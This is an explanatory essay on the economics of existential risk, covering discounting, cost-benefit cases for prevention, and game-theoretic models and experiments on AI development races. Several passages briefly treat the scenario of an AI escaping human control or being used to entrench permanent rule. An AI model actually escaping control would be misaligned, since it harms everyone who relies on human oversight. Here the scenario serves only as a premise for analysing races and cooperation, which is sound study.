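The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a sensible society moves workers and research from consumption into safety. In his model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model assumes the danger comes from consumption, when the main fears concern technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. The model also assumes that society divides its resources in the best way, although countries have reasons to let others pay for safety.

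Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid or a volcano. But Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in 10,000, so removing it would barely reduce the total risk. A hostile AI or an engineered pathogen could travel to Mars with the colonists. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but humanity won't be able to build them for millennia.

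AI provides a better reason to expect the risk to fall. The danger from badly specified goals may come mainly when people first build systems they cannot control. If they get through that period with reliable methods, they need not face the same danger every century. A very capable AI might also help to manage other risks, an argument that Thorstad mentions but leaves aside. But later inventions could bring new dangers, and an AI powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also make a bad government permanent.

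The hypothesis is therefore far from established, but it matters even if it is improbable. Someone who gives the one-century version a 10% chance, and otherwise expects constant risk, should value the 10% cut at about 17v. With a 1% chance, the value is still 1.8v. Thorstad's objections would have to lower the probability well below 1% for his simplest model to be a good guide.

### Discounting

Economists usually reduce the value of future benefits by a fixed percentage, the discount rate, for each year of delay. At a rate d, a benefit t years away keeps a share 1/(1 + d)ᵗ of its value. A benefit 500 years away keeps about 61% of its value at a rate of 0.1%, and about 0.06% at 1.5%. Two analysts who agree on every fact about the future could therefore differ a thousandfold in how they value it because they use different rates.

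Some reasons for discounting apply only to money. A dollar invested today will buy more later, and an extra dollar means less to richer descendants. *Pure time preference* is more controversial because it gives less weight to people's welfare simply because it comes later. Many philosophers reject it on the grounds that a delay doesn't make an injury matter less, as MacAskill's example of the broken glass illustrates.

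Nicholas Stern, who led a 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government, agreed with the philosophers. He still used a pure time preference of 0.1% a year, to account for the chance that humanity would die out and nobody would be alive to enjoy future benefits. A yearly chance of 0.1% is about 9.5% a century. The figure was an assumption, with no more data behind it than the estimates above. The economist William Nordhaus, one of Stern's critics, used 1.5% and concluded that action on climate change was much less urgent.

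Ord's estimate of a one in six existential risk per century corresponds to roughly 0.18% a year. If the risk stayed at that level, a benefit 500 years away would keep 40% of its weight. Thorstad points out that people who think existential risk is high can discount the far future heavily because of that risk alone, without claiming that later people matter less. A fixed rate would be wrong, however, in a "time of perils", when the risk is high but later falls. With one century at Ord's level of risk followed by four safe ones, the weight after 500 years is 83%. Using a fixed rate also assumes that no policy can change the chance of extinction, so it leaves out the benefit of reducing it.

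### Counting only people alive today

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley avoid most of these disputes by looking ten years ahead and asking what prevention is worth to Americans. They consider disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% for full-scale nuclear war gives a 17% risk over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

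Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than 400 billion dollars over the decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then value that reduction as a government agency would:

1. A disaster that kills 5 billion of 9 billion people kills five in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
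2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. The Department of Transportation values a life at between about 7 and 16.5 million dollars, judging by what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. The lowest figure gives 1.27 trillion dollars.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting it at 7%, the highest rate that American regulators use, leaves 646 billion.
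5. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are alive now. Their share is 517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

The assumed reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit everything known about ours, and think it plausible that the package would prevent a disaster in at least one. The package would fail the cost-benefit test if the true reduction were below about 0.08 points. It would also fail if the risk were a tenth of what they assume and the package reduced it by the same proportion.

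Their other assumptions are deliberately conservative, though. If the package reduces the risk by 0.5 points, which they think more realistic, and a life is valued at $11.8 million with a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, twenty times the cost. The benefit would then exceed the cost even if the risk were only a tenth as high. So the conclusion can hold despite a large error in the risk estimate, provided the measures work reasonably well.

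The case for pandemic measures can rest on pandemics of a kind that has already happened. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at 16 trillion dollars, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth 32 billion dollars a year, more than the proposed measures cost.

Shulman and Thornley conclude that longtermists should ask governments to fund whatever passes such a test and no more. They think this would reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy that put the far future first, since the cheapest and most effective measures pass the test and each further measure leaves less risk for the next to reduce. Refuges are an exception because they would save few people now alive. But if each American were willing to pay $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, that would justify spending $1.65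 billion a year on refuges. How steeply the returns fall is a guess, but governments can fund the measures that pass without settling it.

### Very small chances of very large gains

Suppose someone had a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of securing the 10⁵⁸ future lives in Bostrom's estimate. In expectation that is 10¹⁸ lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. A person who always maximises expected value would let everyone on Earth die for that chance. Philosophers call this willingness to sacrifice so much for a tiny chance of a vast gain *fanaticism*, and many take it as a sign that something is wrong with expected value maximisation.

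Longtermists reply that the risks they worry about are not tiny. That is true, but one person's effect on them is very small. If 400 billion dollars buys a reduction of 0.1 percentage points and every dollar helps equally, a donor who gives 10,000 dollars lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 40 billion. One taxpayer's contribution to a flood barrier also has a very small effect, yet people don't consider flood barriers fanatical. A government decides on the whole programme, which has about a one in a thousand chance of making a difference.

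Ignoring every probability below some threshold would allow a million people to each impose a separate one-in-a-million risk of destruction on a city, though together they would probably destroy it. It is also hard to say where the threshold should be. Most people would give up a certainty of saving a million lives for a 99% chance of saving ten million, and might accept another trade that again multiplied the lives by ten and the probability by 0.99. After a thousand such trades, they would have about one chance in 23,000 of saving an unimaginable number of lives. Many people would reject that final gamble, even though each trade leading to it seemed sensible.

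No theory handles all these cases well. This is a good reason not to base policy on 10⁵⁸ future lives, but it barely weakens the cost-benefit case, which depends on a plausible chance of saving people who already exist.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Critics also doubt that anyone can tell which actions make the distant future better. Even a small choice can change who is born centuries later, as energy policy did in Parfit's example. Philosophers call the resulting ignorance *cluelessness*. This ignorance often doesn't affect which choice is best. If driving to work by another road is as likely to lead to the birth of a future tyrant as to prevent it, the two possibilities cancel out.

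The good and bad effects of trying to reduce a risk do not simply cancel out when there are specific reasons to expect both. Research into dangerous pathogens may lead to a vaccine or help someone make a weapon. A refuge could help survivors rebuild, but it might also make leaders more willing to risk a war. Work on AI safety can make a system easier to control and therefore more profitable to build. An analyst can assign a probability to each effect, but another analyst could choose different probabilities and reach the opposite conclusion.

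Longtermists answer that extinction is unusually easy to reason about over long periods because it is permanent. Someone who prevents it does not need to predict what later generations will do, only that they will exist. This argument supports the goal of preventing extinction but does not always help in choosing how to prevent it, as the examples of the pathogen research and the refuge show. It also assumes that the future would be good on balance.

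The objection applies much less to some measures than to others. There are few obvious ways that better protective equipment and earlier detection of outbreaks could make a catastrophe more likely, and they help within years, so people can check whether they work. Slowing a technology or giving one authority control over it could matter far more, but the effects depend on how rivals respond.

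## Models of why states and companies fail to cooperate

A company that slows its work on a dangerous technology may make everyone safer, or it may only let a less careful rival take the lead. Game theorists study such choices by listing what each player gets from every combination of actions, then looking for an *equilibrium*, a combination in which no player could gain by changing only its own action. An equilibrium can be terrible for every player, so governments may fail to avert a danger even when they fully understand it.

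### Whose efforts count

When fifty countries share the cost of a safeguard, as in the earlier example, the result depends on the total they pay. In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes goods that depend on total contributions from those that depend on a single best effort and those that depend on the weakest link.

Asteroid defence needs only a single best effort, meaning one successful mission. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives the example of an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly wipe out humanity. A large country would gain so much from stopping it that it would pay the whole cost if it had to. But according to a review of *Why Cooperate?*, leaders would still rather have another country pay if it could afford to, so the world may underinvest in such defences.

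Containing a pathogen depends on the weakest link, because one country that lets an outbreak spread can undo the work of all the others. If each of fifty countries has a 99% chance of containing its own outbreak, the chance that all of them succeed is about 61%. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that all succeed falls to about 0.5%. Rich countries gain more by helping the weakest health systems than by perfecting their own.

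AI combines two of these problems. Research on how to control advanced systems is mostly a best-effort good, since one laboratory can publish a method that protects everyone. Preventing the creation of a system that nobody can control is a weakest-link problem, because everyone able to build one must hold back. A single rich government could fund the research, but it could not as easily pay every potential developer to hold back.

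### Why large gains can produce small treaties

No court can compel a sovereign state to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that every member prefers to keep it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found in two models that such treaties achieved little when many countries shared a resource. They also tend to have few members, or to require little of them, when the gains from cooperation are large.

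An invented example shows why. A hundred countries can each clean up their pollution at a cost of 10, and each clean-up is worth 3 to every country. If all did so, each would gain 290, but a country that acts alone loses 7. Suppose the members of a treaty clean up whenever this leaves them better off as a group. Three members would each pay 10 for a benefit of 9, so they would do nothing. Four members would each pay 10 for a benefit of 12, so they would clean up, and none would leave because the other three would then stop. A fifth country would gain 5 as a member but 12 by staying out. The treaty therefore stops at four members and achieves 4% of the possible gain.

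Now suppose each clean-up is worth only 0.11 to every country. Members then benefit from the treaty only if there are at least 91 of them, and it is stable at that size. It achieves 91% of the possible gain, but the possible gain is only 100, compared with 29,000 in the previous case. Many signatories may therefore mean that a treaty had little to achieve.

Negotiators can keep more countries in a treaty by requiring less of each. Demanding obligations give members a strong temptation to cheat, so they need to be backed by severe punishment. But countries that punish a cheater by no longer cutting their own pollution also hurt themselves, and they may prefer to forgive the cheater and resume cooperation. Everyone can foresee this, so only mild punishments are credible, and these can support only modest obligations. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued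 that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions might do both, as they did in the treaty to protect the ozone layer, but he warned that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy.

In the example, every clean-up helps a little, whatever the others do. If the members instead knew that disaster would follow as soon as one of them left, nobody would leave, provided each was confident that the others would stay. According to lecture slides on Barrett's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2016), states struggle to enforce cooperation but find it relatively easy to coordinate.

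### The same race as three different games

A race between two sides can be either kind of problem. Suppose a new technology is worth 100. If both sides hold back, they develop it safely and get 50 each. If only one races, there is a catastrophe with probability q, which leaves both with nothing. Otherwise, the racer gets 100 and its rival gets 20 as the technology spreads. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is p, and each gets 50 if it is avoided.

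| Risk if one races (q) | Risk if both race (p) | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 50 | 80 | 16 | 35 |
| 0.55 | 0.6 | 50 | 45 | 9 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 8 | 5 |

The top row is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each side does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (80 against 50) or races (35 against 16). Both sides therefore race and get 35 each, though they could have had 50 each by holding back. Talking doesn't help, because each side would break an agreement to hold back even if it expected the other to keep it.

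With the risks in the middle row, the race becomes an *assurance game*. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does (50 against 45), but to race if the other races (20 against 9). Both sides holding back and both sides racing are equilibria, and reaching the first, better one depends on trust. A side should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 69% likely to do the same. Inspections and hotlines can therefore work by building trust, even without any power to punish.

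In the bottom row, holding back is better for each side whatever its rival does, so each would stop even if it expected the other to keep racing.

More generally, if one side holds back, the other does best to hold back too once q exceeds one half, because a lone racer then expects less than its safe share of 50. If one side races, the other does best to hold back if 20(1 − q) is more than 50(1 − p), which requires the second racer to add a great deal of danger. If q is 0.2 and p is 0.9, each side wants to race alone but would rather give way than have both race, which game theorists call a game of chicken.

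Repetition can help even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that the sides in the top row compete for a new prize every year, that a catastrophe ends the game for good, and that each side will race forever once the other has raced. Both will then hold back if they value next year's payoff at just over half of this year's. However, Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary paper written with AI assistance, points out that such cooperation needs patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can see. He thinks that AI development does not meet these conditions and that racing is always the better choice for each developer. A race that gives the winner a permanent lead is indeed hard to repeat. But whether racing is the better choice depends on the size of the danger, as the table shows.

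### Early models of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016) is an early formal model of a race to build the first AI. Each of n teams has some capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. *Enmity*, e, measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

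Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that ability matters more than cutting corners. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and it values winning over losing at s × e. It also adds ε to the danger in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

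s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With μ at 2, two teams with the maximum enmity take every precaution. Five such teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving their enmity lowers it to 20%.

Information makes this race more dangerous. With two bitter rivals and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But when both enmity and μ are low, it can be safer for each team to know both capabilities than only its own.

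Two assumptions make the model especially pessimistic. The first is that a disaster is never worse for a team than a bitter enemy's victory, even though it might kill everyone on the team. The second is that the teams choose their precautions only once, so none of them can slow down on condition that the others do.

### Racing or pacing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed *pacing* AI development, or slowing it so that safety work can keep up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies interested only in profit would do this without a government. In their model, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or institutions, rises at a fixed speed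 g below 1.

Disaster cannot strike while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any time and ends both firms' profits for good. The *hazard*, the rate at which disaster strikes, depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold. Until disaster strikes, a firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at a lower rate β as its rival's capability advances.

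Pacing firms wait for safety to catch up, then advance together at speed g. The result depends on the *effective hazard*, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

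The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. The upper cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets by racing when its rival will race regardless. Suppose racing adds 40 percentage points a year to a firm's own profit growth and takes 20 points from its rival's, and safety advances at half of top speed. The cutoffs are hazards of 10% and 20% a year.

With a constant hazard of 9% a year, the firms would race, and the chance of disaster within ten years would be 59%. Both firms prefer racing together to pacing together because they count only their own lost profits and ignore the harm to everyone else, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma between them. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about that harm. Without such concern or a law, even two firms that cooperated perfectly could choose a level of danger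 that the public would not accept.

Between 10% and 20%, the firms are in something like an assurance game. Both would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Above 20%, a leading firm gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never will. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience favour pacing. Firms that are already far above the threshold may keep racing because they would lose too much by waiting.

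These results assume that each firm can see the other's progress. In practice, companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a capability and revealing it. During the delay, a firm can build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out and starts racing. With the cutoffs above and a discount rate of 30% a year, their formula implies that pacing can survive a delay of up to about three years if the hazard is 15% a year, but only about six months if it is 11%. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however open the firms are, and above the upper one it can survive any delay. Outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the delay, so they would help most when the hazard is just above the lower cutoff.

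Openness was harmful in the model by Armstrong and colleagues because a team could use what it learned only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In this model, a firm can also use what it learns to match another firm's restraint. Information is therefore more likely to help if the players can still change their behavior.

### When a state would want a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would each want a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. A state can pause, which makes its system safe if it wins, or race, which improves its chance of winning but leads to catastrophe in 15% of its wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all).

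Let L be a state's chance of losing if both sides make the same choice, and let s be 0.85, the chance that a racer's victory is safe. Let B be (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state prefers to pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × L − 1

and prefers to pause even against a rival that races if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (eᴮ − 1) × L − 1

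For two equally matched states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause, even without trust, if C is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in an assurance game. A large lead can create another problem, in which the leader pauses but the laggard races because it has little chance of winning without taking more risk, while the leader has little to gain from it. For example, if W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, this happens for any C between about 1.4 and 3.6.

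A government that expected a catastrophe to kill its whole population would surely put C far above nine. In this model it would then have no reason to race an equal, provided it also believed in the 15% risk. If it thought racing gave the same boost but carried only a 1% risk, the thresholds in the top row would rise to about 38 and 171. So the argument depends at least as much on how likely governments think a catastrophe is as on how bad they think it would be.

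Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and government action since 2023 to argue that concern is rising. These show that more people are worried, but they don't measure what a government would give up. One example, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, lasted only until the next president took office. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

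### Why companies race so fast

A firm may race because it wants to beat its rivals, or because others will bear most of the danger it creates. Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period after AI automates the engineering of AI systems and before it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their compute (processing power) to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

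Gan asks how much one more month of delay must lower the hazard before a lab will accept the delay. If a rule bound every lab, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough to offset the later profits. A racing lab needs about 8.3 points: 0.25 to offset the later profits, 0.5 because it counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 because it is competing for the prize.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
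| --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The racing labs get through the period in 18 months, while labs under the common rule take 69 months. The two motives reinforce each other, so the importance of the contest depends on which motive one removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe rather than 75%.

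These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is far above the survey medians for AI risk. Gan also chose the strength of the contest to make racing labs spend half their compute on research, so the contest's large role partly results from that choice. No contest strength leads to that half share if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.

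In this model, if one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would achieve if applied to every lab.

Labs would also slow to the common pace if they immediately published every advance in capability, because none could get ahead. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave out private work, and that foreign rivals can read them. Publication would also give those capabilities to people who want to cause harm, a danger the model omits.

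### What the results depend on

All these models assume that a catastrophe would hurt every player. That is plausible if an AI escapes everyone's control, but much less plausible if one player uses AI to establish a tyranny. The winner might consider its own permanent rule a success, even though the losers would consider it an existential catastrophe. Fear of a rival's permanent rule is a reason to race, so telling governments that AI will bring unlimited power could undo the effect of warning them that they could lose control of it.

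Cooperation also requires the players to roughly agree about the size of the danger. Suppose one side of the two-player race believes the risks in the top row of the table and the other believes those in the middle row. The optimist will race. The pessimist would hold back if it could trust the other side to do the same, but it knows what the optimist believes, so it races too. The AI researchers in the 2024 survey disagreed by more than these two players do. Shared evidence about the danger could therefore help cooperation as much as a treaty.

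Disagreement matters more as the number of players grows. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of judging the danger small enough to ignore, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two developers and 65% with ten. More players also usually increase competition. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Roussel and colleagues have only two players, so they probably make restraint look easier than it would be in an industry with many developers.

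### People who cannot bargain

Later generations cannot act in any of these games. Living rivals can hold each other to a promise by threatening to retaliate, for example by racing if the other side does. People not yet born cannot make such threats, so their interests affect the outcome only if someone alive now chooses to consider them.

Valuing the future can change the game. Suppose that each side in the two-player race also values humanity's survival at F, whoever wins the prize. With the risks in the top row, holding back together is worth 50 + F, and racing alone is worth 0.8 × (100 + F). If F is above 150, or 1.5 times the value of the prize, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. If F is above 190, each side holds back whatever the other does. Concern for the future and cooperation between rivals can therefore support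 each other, even if that concern is limited.

However, both sides need to value survival highly and keep doing so. If only one side values survival at 170, its rival still races, which makes racing the better choice for the first side too. Roussel and colleagues note that a ruling party in the United States competes for the presidency every four years, so it may prefer measures that help it soon to those that serve the country in the long run. Even a government that cares deeply about the future cannot guarantee that its successor will, and a rival that expects a change of policy has less reason to trust its promises.

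## Experiments on cooperation under the threat of catastrophe

Experimenters can put small sums of real money at stake and see what people do, whereas game theorists have to assume how much people care about others.

### A resource shared with later groups

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They put the players into groups of five, called generations. The first group received a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80% chance of another. Players received 50 cents for taking part and up to a dollar for the units they took, so leaving half the pool cost each of them about 50 cents.

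Most players cooperated, with 68% taking ten units or fewer. But the second group found only four of the 18 pools full, the third found two, and the fourth found none. If every cooperator takes exactly ten units, one player who takes more is enough to exhaust the pool. The chance that five random players all cooperate is 0.68⁵, or about 15%.

In another version, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools then survived until the game ended. Selfish players would still have voted to take everything, because only later groups gained from restraint. The vote helped because three cooperators could outvote two greedy players. If 68% of players cooperate, cooperators have a majority in about 81% of groups. The share of cooperators also rose to 88%, which gives them a majority in almost 99% of groups. Hauser and colleagues think the vote reassured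 people who hold back only if others do, since nobody could end up with less than the rest of the group.

Hauser and colleagues then let two of the five players ignore the vote and take what they liked. To see how each rule would work over a long period, they formed simulated groups from the players' real decisions. In these simulations, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when two players could ignore it. The researchers compare this partly binding vote to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

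Voting still worked fairly well when people had to take less to sustain the pool. Each time the researchers lowered the safe limit by ten units, a pool's chance of surviving a generation fell by about 15 percentage points. Only about half the recruits passed both quizzes on the rules, and the analysis leaves out the rest. This is a weakness of the study because people who understand a dilemma quickly may behave differently from those who don't.

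A vote among living people still excludes future people. In *Future Design*, a method that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues developed in Japan, some participants represent them. In a laboratory experiment by Kamijo, Komiya, Mifune and Saijo (2017), groups of three chose between an option that paid them more but reduced what later groups could earn, and one that paid them less and left later groups unharmed. Of the ordinary groups, 28% chose to protect later groups. When one of the three members was assigned to represent future generations, 60% did.

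The payoffs were the same in both cases, so the role itself, or the discussion it started, must have changed people's choices. It is less clear how deep the change went, because someone just asked to speak for the future can guess what the experimenters hope to see, and may play along when it costs a few hundred yen. Several Japanese towns have since used the method in real planning, where the costs are larger.

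### A danger the players face themselves

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, studied a loss that the players themselves would bear. Each student in a group of six received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If the fund fell short, they had a 90% chance of losing all of that money in ten groups, a 50% chance in another ten and a 10% chance in the last ten.

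Half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one group did at 50%, and none did at 10%. A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept the other €20 for certain if the group reached the target. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So the groups that faced a 10% risk were right to save their money, and those that faced a 50% risk had nothing to gain on average by reaching the target.

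The failures at 90% are more worrying because everyone in those groups would have been better off reaching the target. They missed it narrowly, so they paid most of the cost of prevention and usually suffered the loss as well. Success depended on trust because this is an assurance game.

The results at 10% are weak evidence of how people would respond to a 10% risk of extinction. The students could lose only what remained of their €40, and prevention would have cost them half of the original €40. A government that believed there was a 10% chance of losing its whole population would face a very different trade-off.

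Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, used a similar game but varied when the reward for success would arrive. Some players would receive it the next day and others several weeks later. For a third set of groups, the reward would go into planting trees, which would benefit other people over several decades. All of these groups missed the target, whereas a delay of several weeks reduced the success rate much less.

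The tree-planting version changed both who received the benefit and when they received it, so it can't show how much of the failure came from impatience and how much from caring less about strangers. People who want to prevent extinction for the sake of later generations face both problems.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied two kinds of uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups nearly always avoided catastrophe when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute, even if they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. When they did not know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed.

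A later experiment by the same pair, described by Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, helps explain why. Players in groups of ten could each contribute up to ten poker chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every member of the group €0.05. If the total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Players could propose a group target and pledge an amount beforehand, but neither was binding.

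Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone has agreed to give 15 chips. A player who withholds one chip saves less than €1 but loses €15. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, its expected size would still be €15 and the choice would be just as easy. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one chip would change the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who contributes it. With the €0.05 return, that player would get €0.20 from a chip that costs €1. The same chip would be worth €2 to the whole group, so the players would again face a prisoner's dilemma.

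The table applies this calculation to each version of the experiment, with ten groups in each.

| Threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | about €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | about €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | about €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | about €0.20 | 0% |

The results fit the theory well. Groups cooperated only when a chip was worth more to its buyer than it cost. Even so, six of the ten groups failed when the threshold lay between 145 and 155, perhaps because their members doubted each other.

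Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning halfway through the game could help groups that started out uncertain about the target. They had 240 people at an Australian university play a version of Milinski's game in groups of six, with $40 per person. Some groups knew that the target was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five of the ten rounds, some of the uncertain groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the more precise warning seemed to reduce catastrophes, and the reduction was too small to be statistically reliable.

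This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it, and no estimate comes close to the precision that helped players cooperate in these games. Better research might therefore do little for cooperation until its estimates are very precise. A treaty could set a definite limit, as governments did when they chose two degrees of warming. But if members did not believe that disaster lay just beyond the limit, they would need some other reason to respect it.

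Promises were also less reliable when players did not know the threshold. They pledged less than they had proposed for the group, and then paid less than they had pledged. When players knew the threshold, their proposals, pledges and payments roughly matched.

A binding vote may help sustain cooperation between generations. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, tested this with 415 players and 40 pools. Successive groups of five drew from each pool, which refilled if a group took no more than 40 units. Half the groups knew this limit, and the others knew only that it was between 30 and 50.

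| | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each player decides alone | 17% of groups preserved the pool | 23% |
| Median vote | 88% | 85% |

A binding vote prevents players from leaving others to pay for the extra margin of safety, as each could hope to do in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. Safety also cost only ten cents per person in the voting experiment, since voters could guarantee that the pool survived by taking six units each instead of eight.

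The study included only 83 group decisions. When Balmford and colleagues regrouped the players' choices at random many times, uncertainty lowered the success rate from 90% to 78% with voting and from 19% to 8% without it. So uncertainty probably does some harm either way, but groups that vote still preserve the pool far more often.

### A race between two imaginary companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, 340 of whom finished, and paired them as rival companies in a technological race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave them a larger immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points,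 worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Only the winner could lose everything earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced the maximum risk of this, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the pair. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

The table shows expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length, for players who make the same choice every time.

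| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

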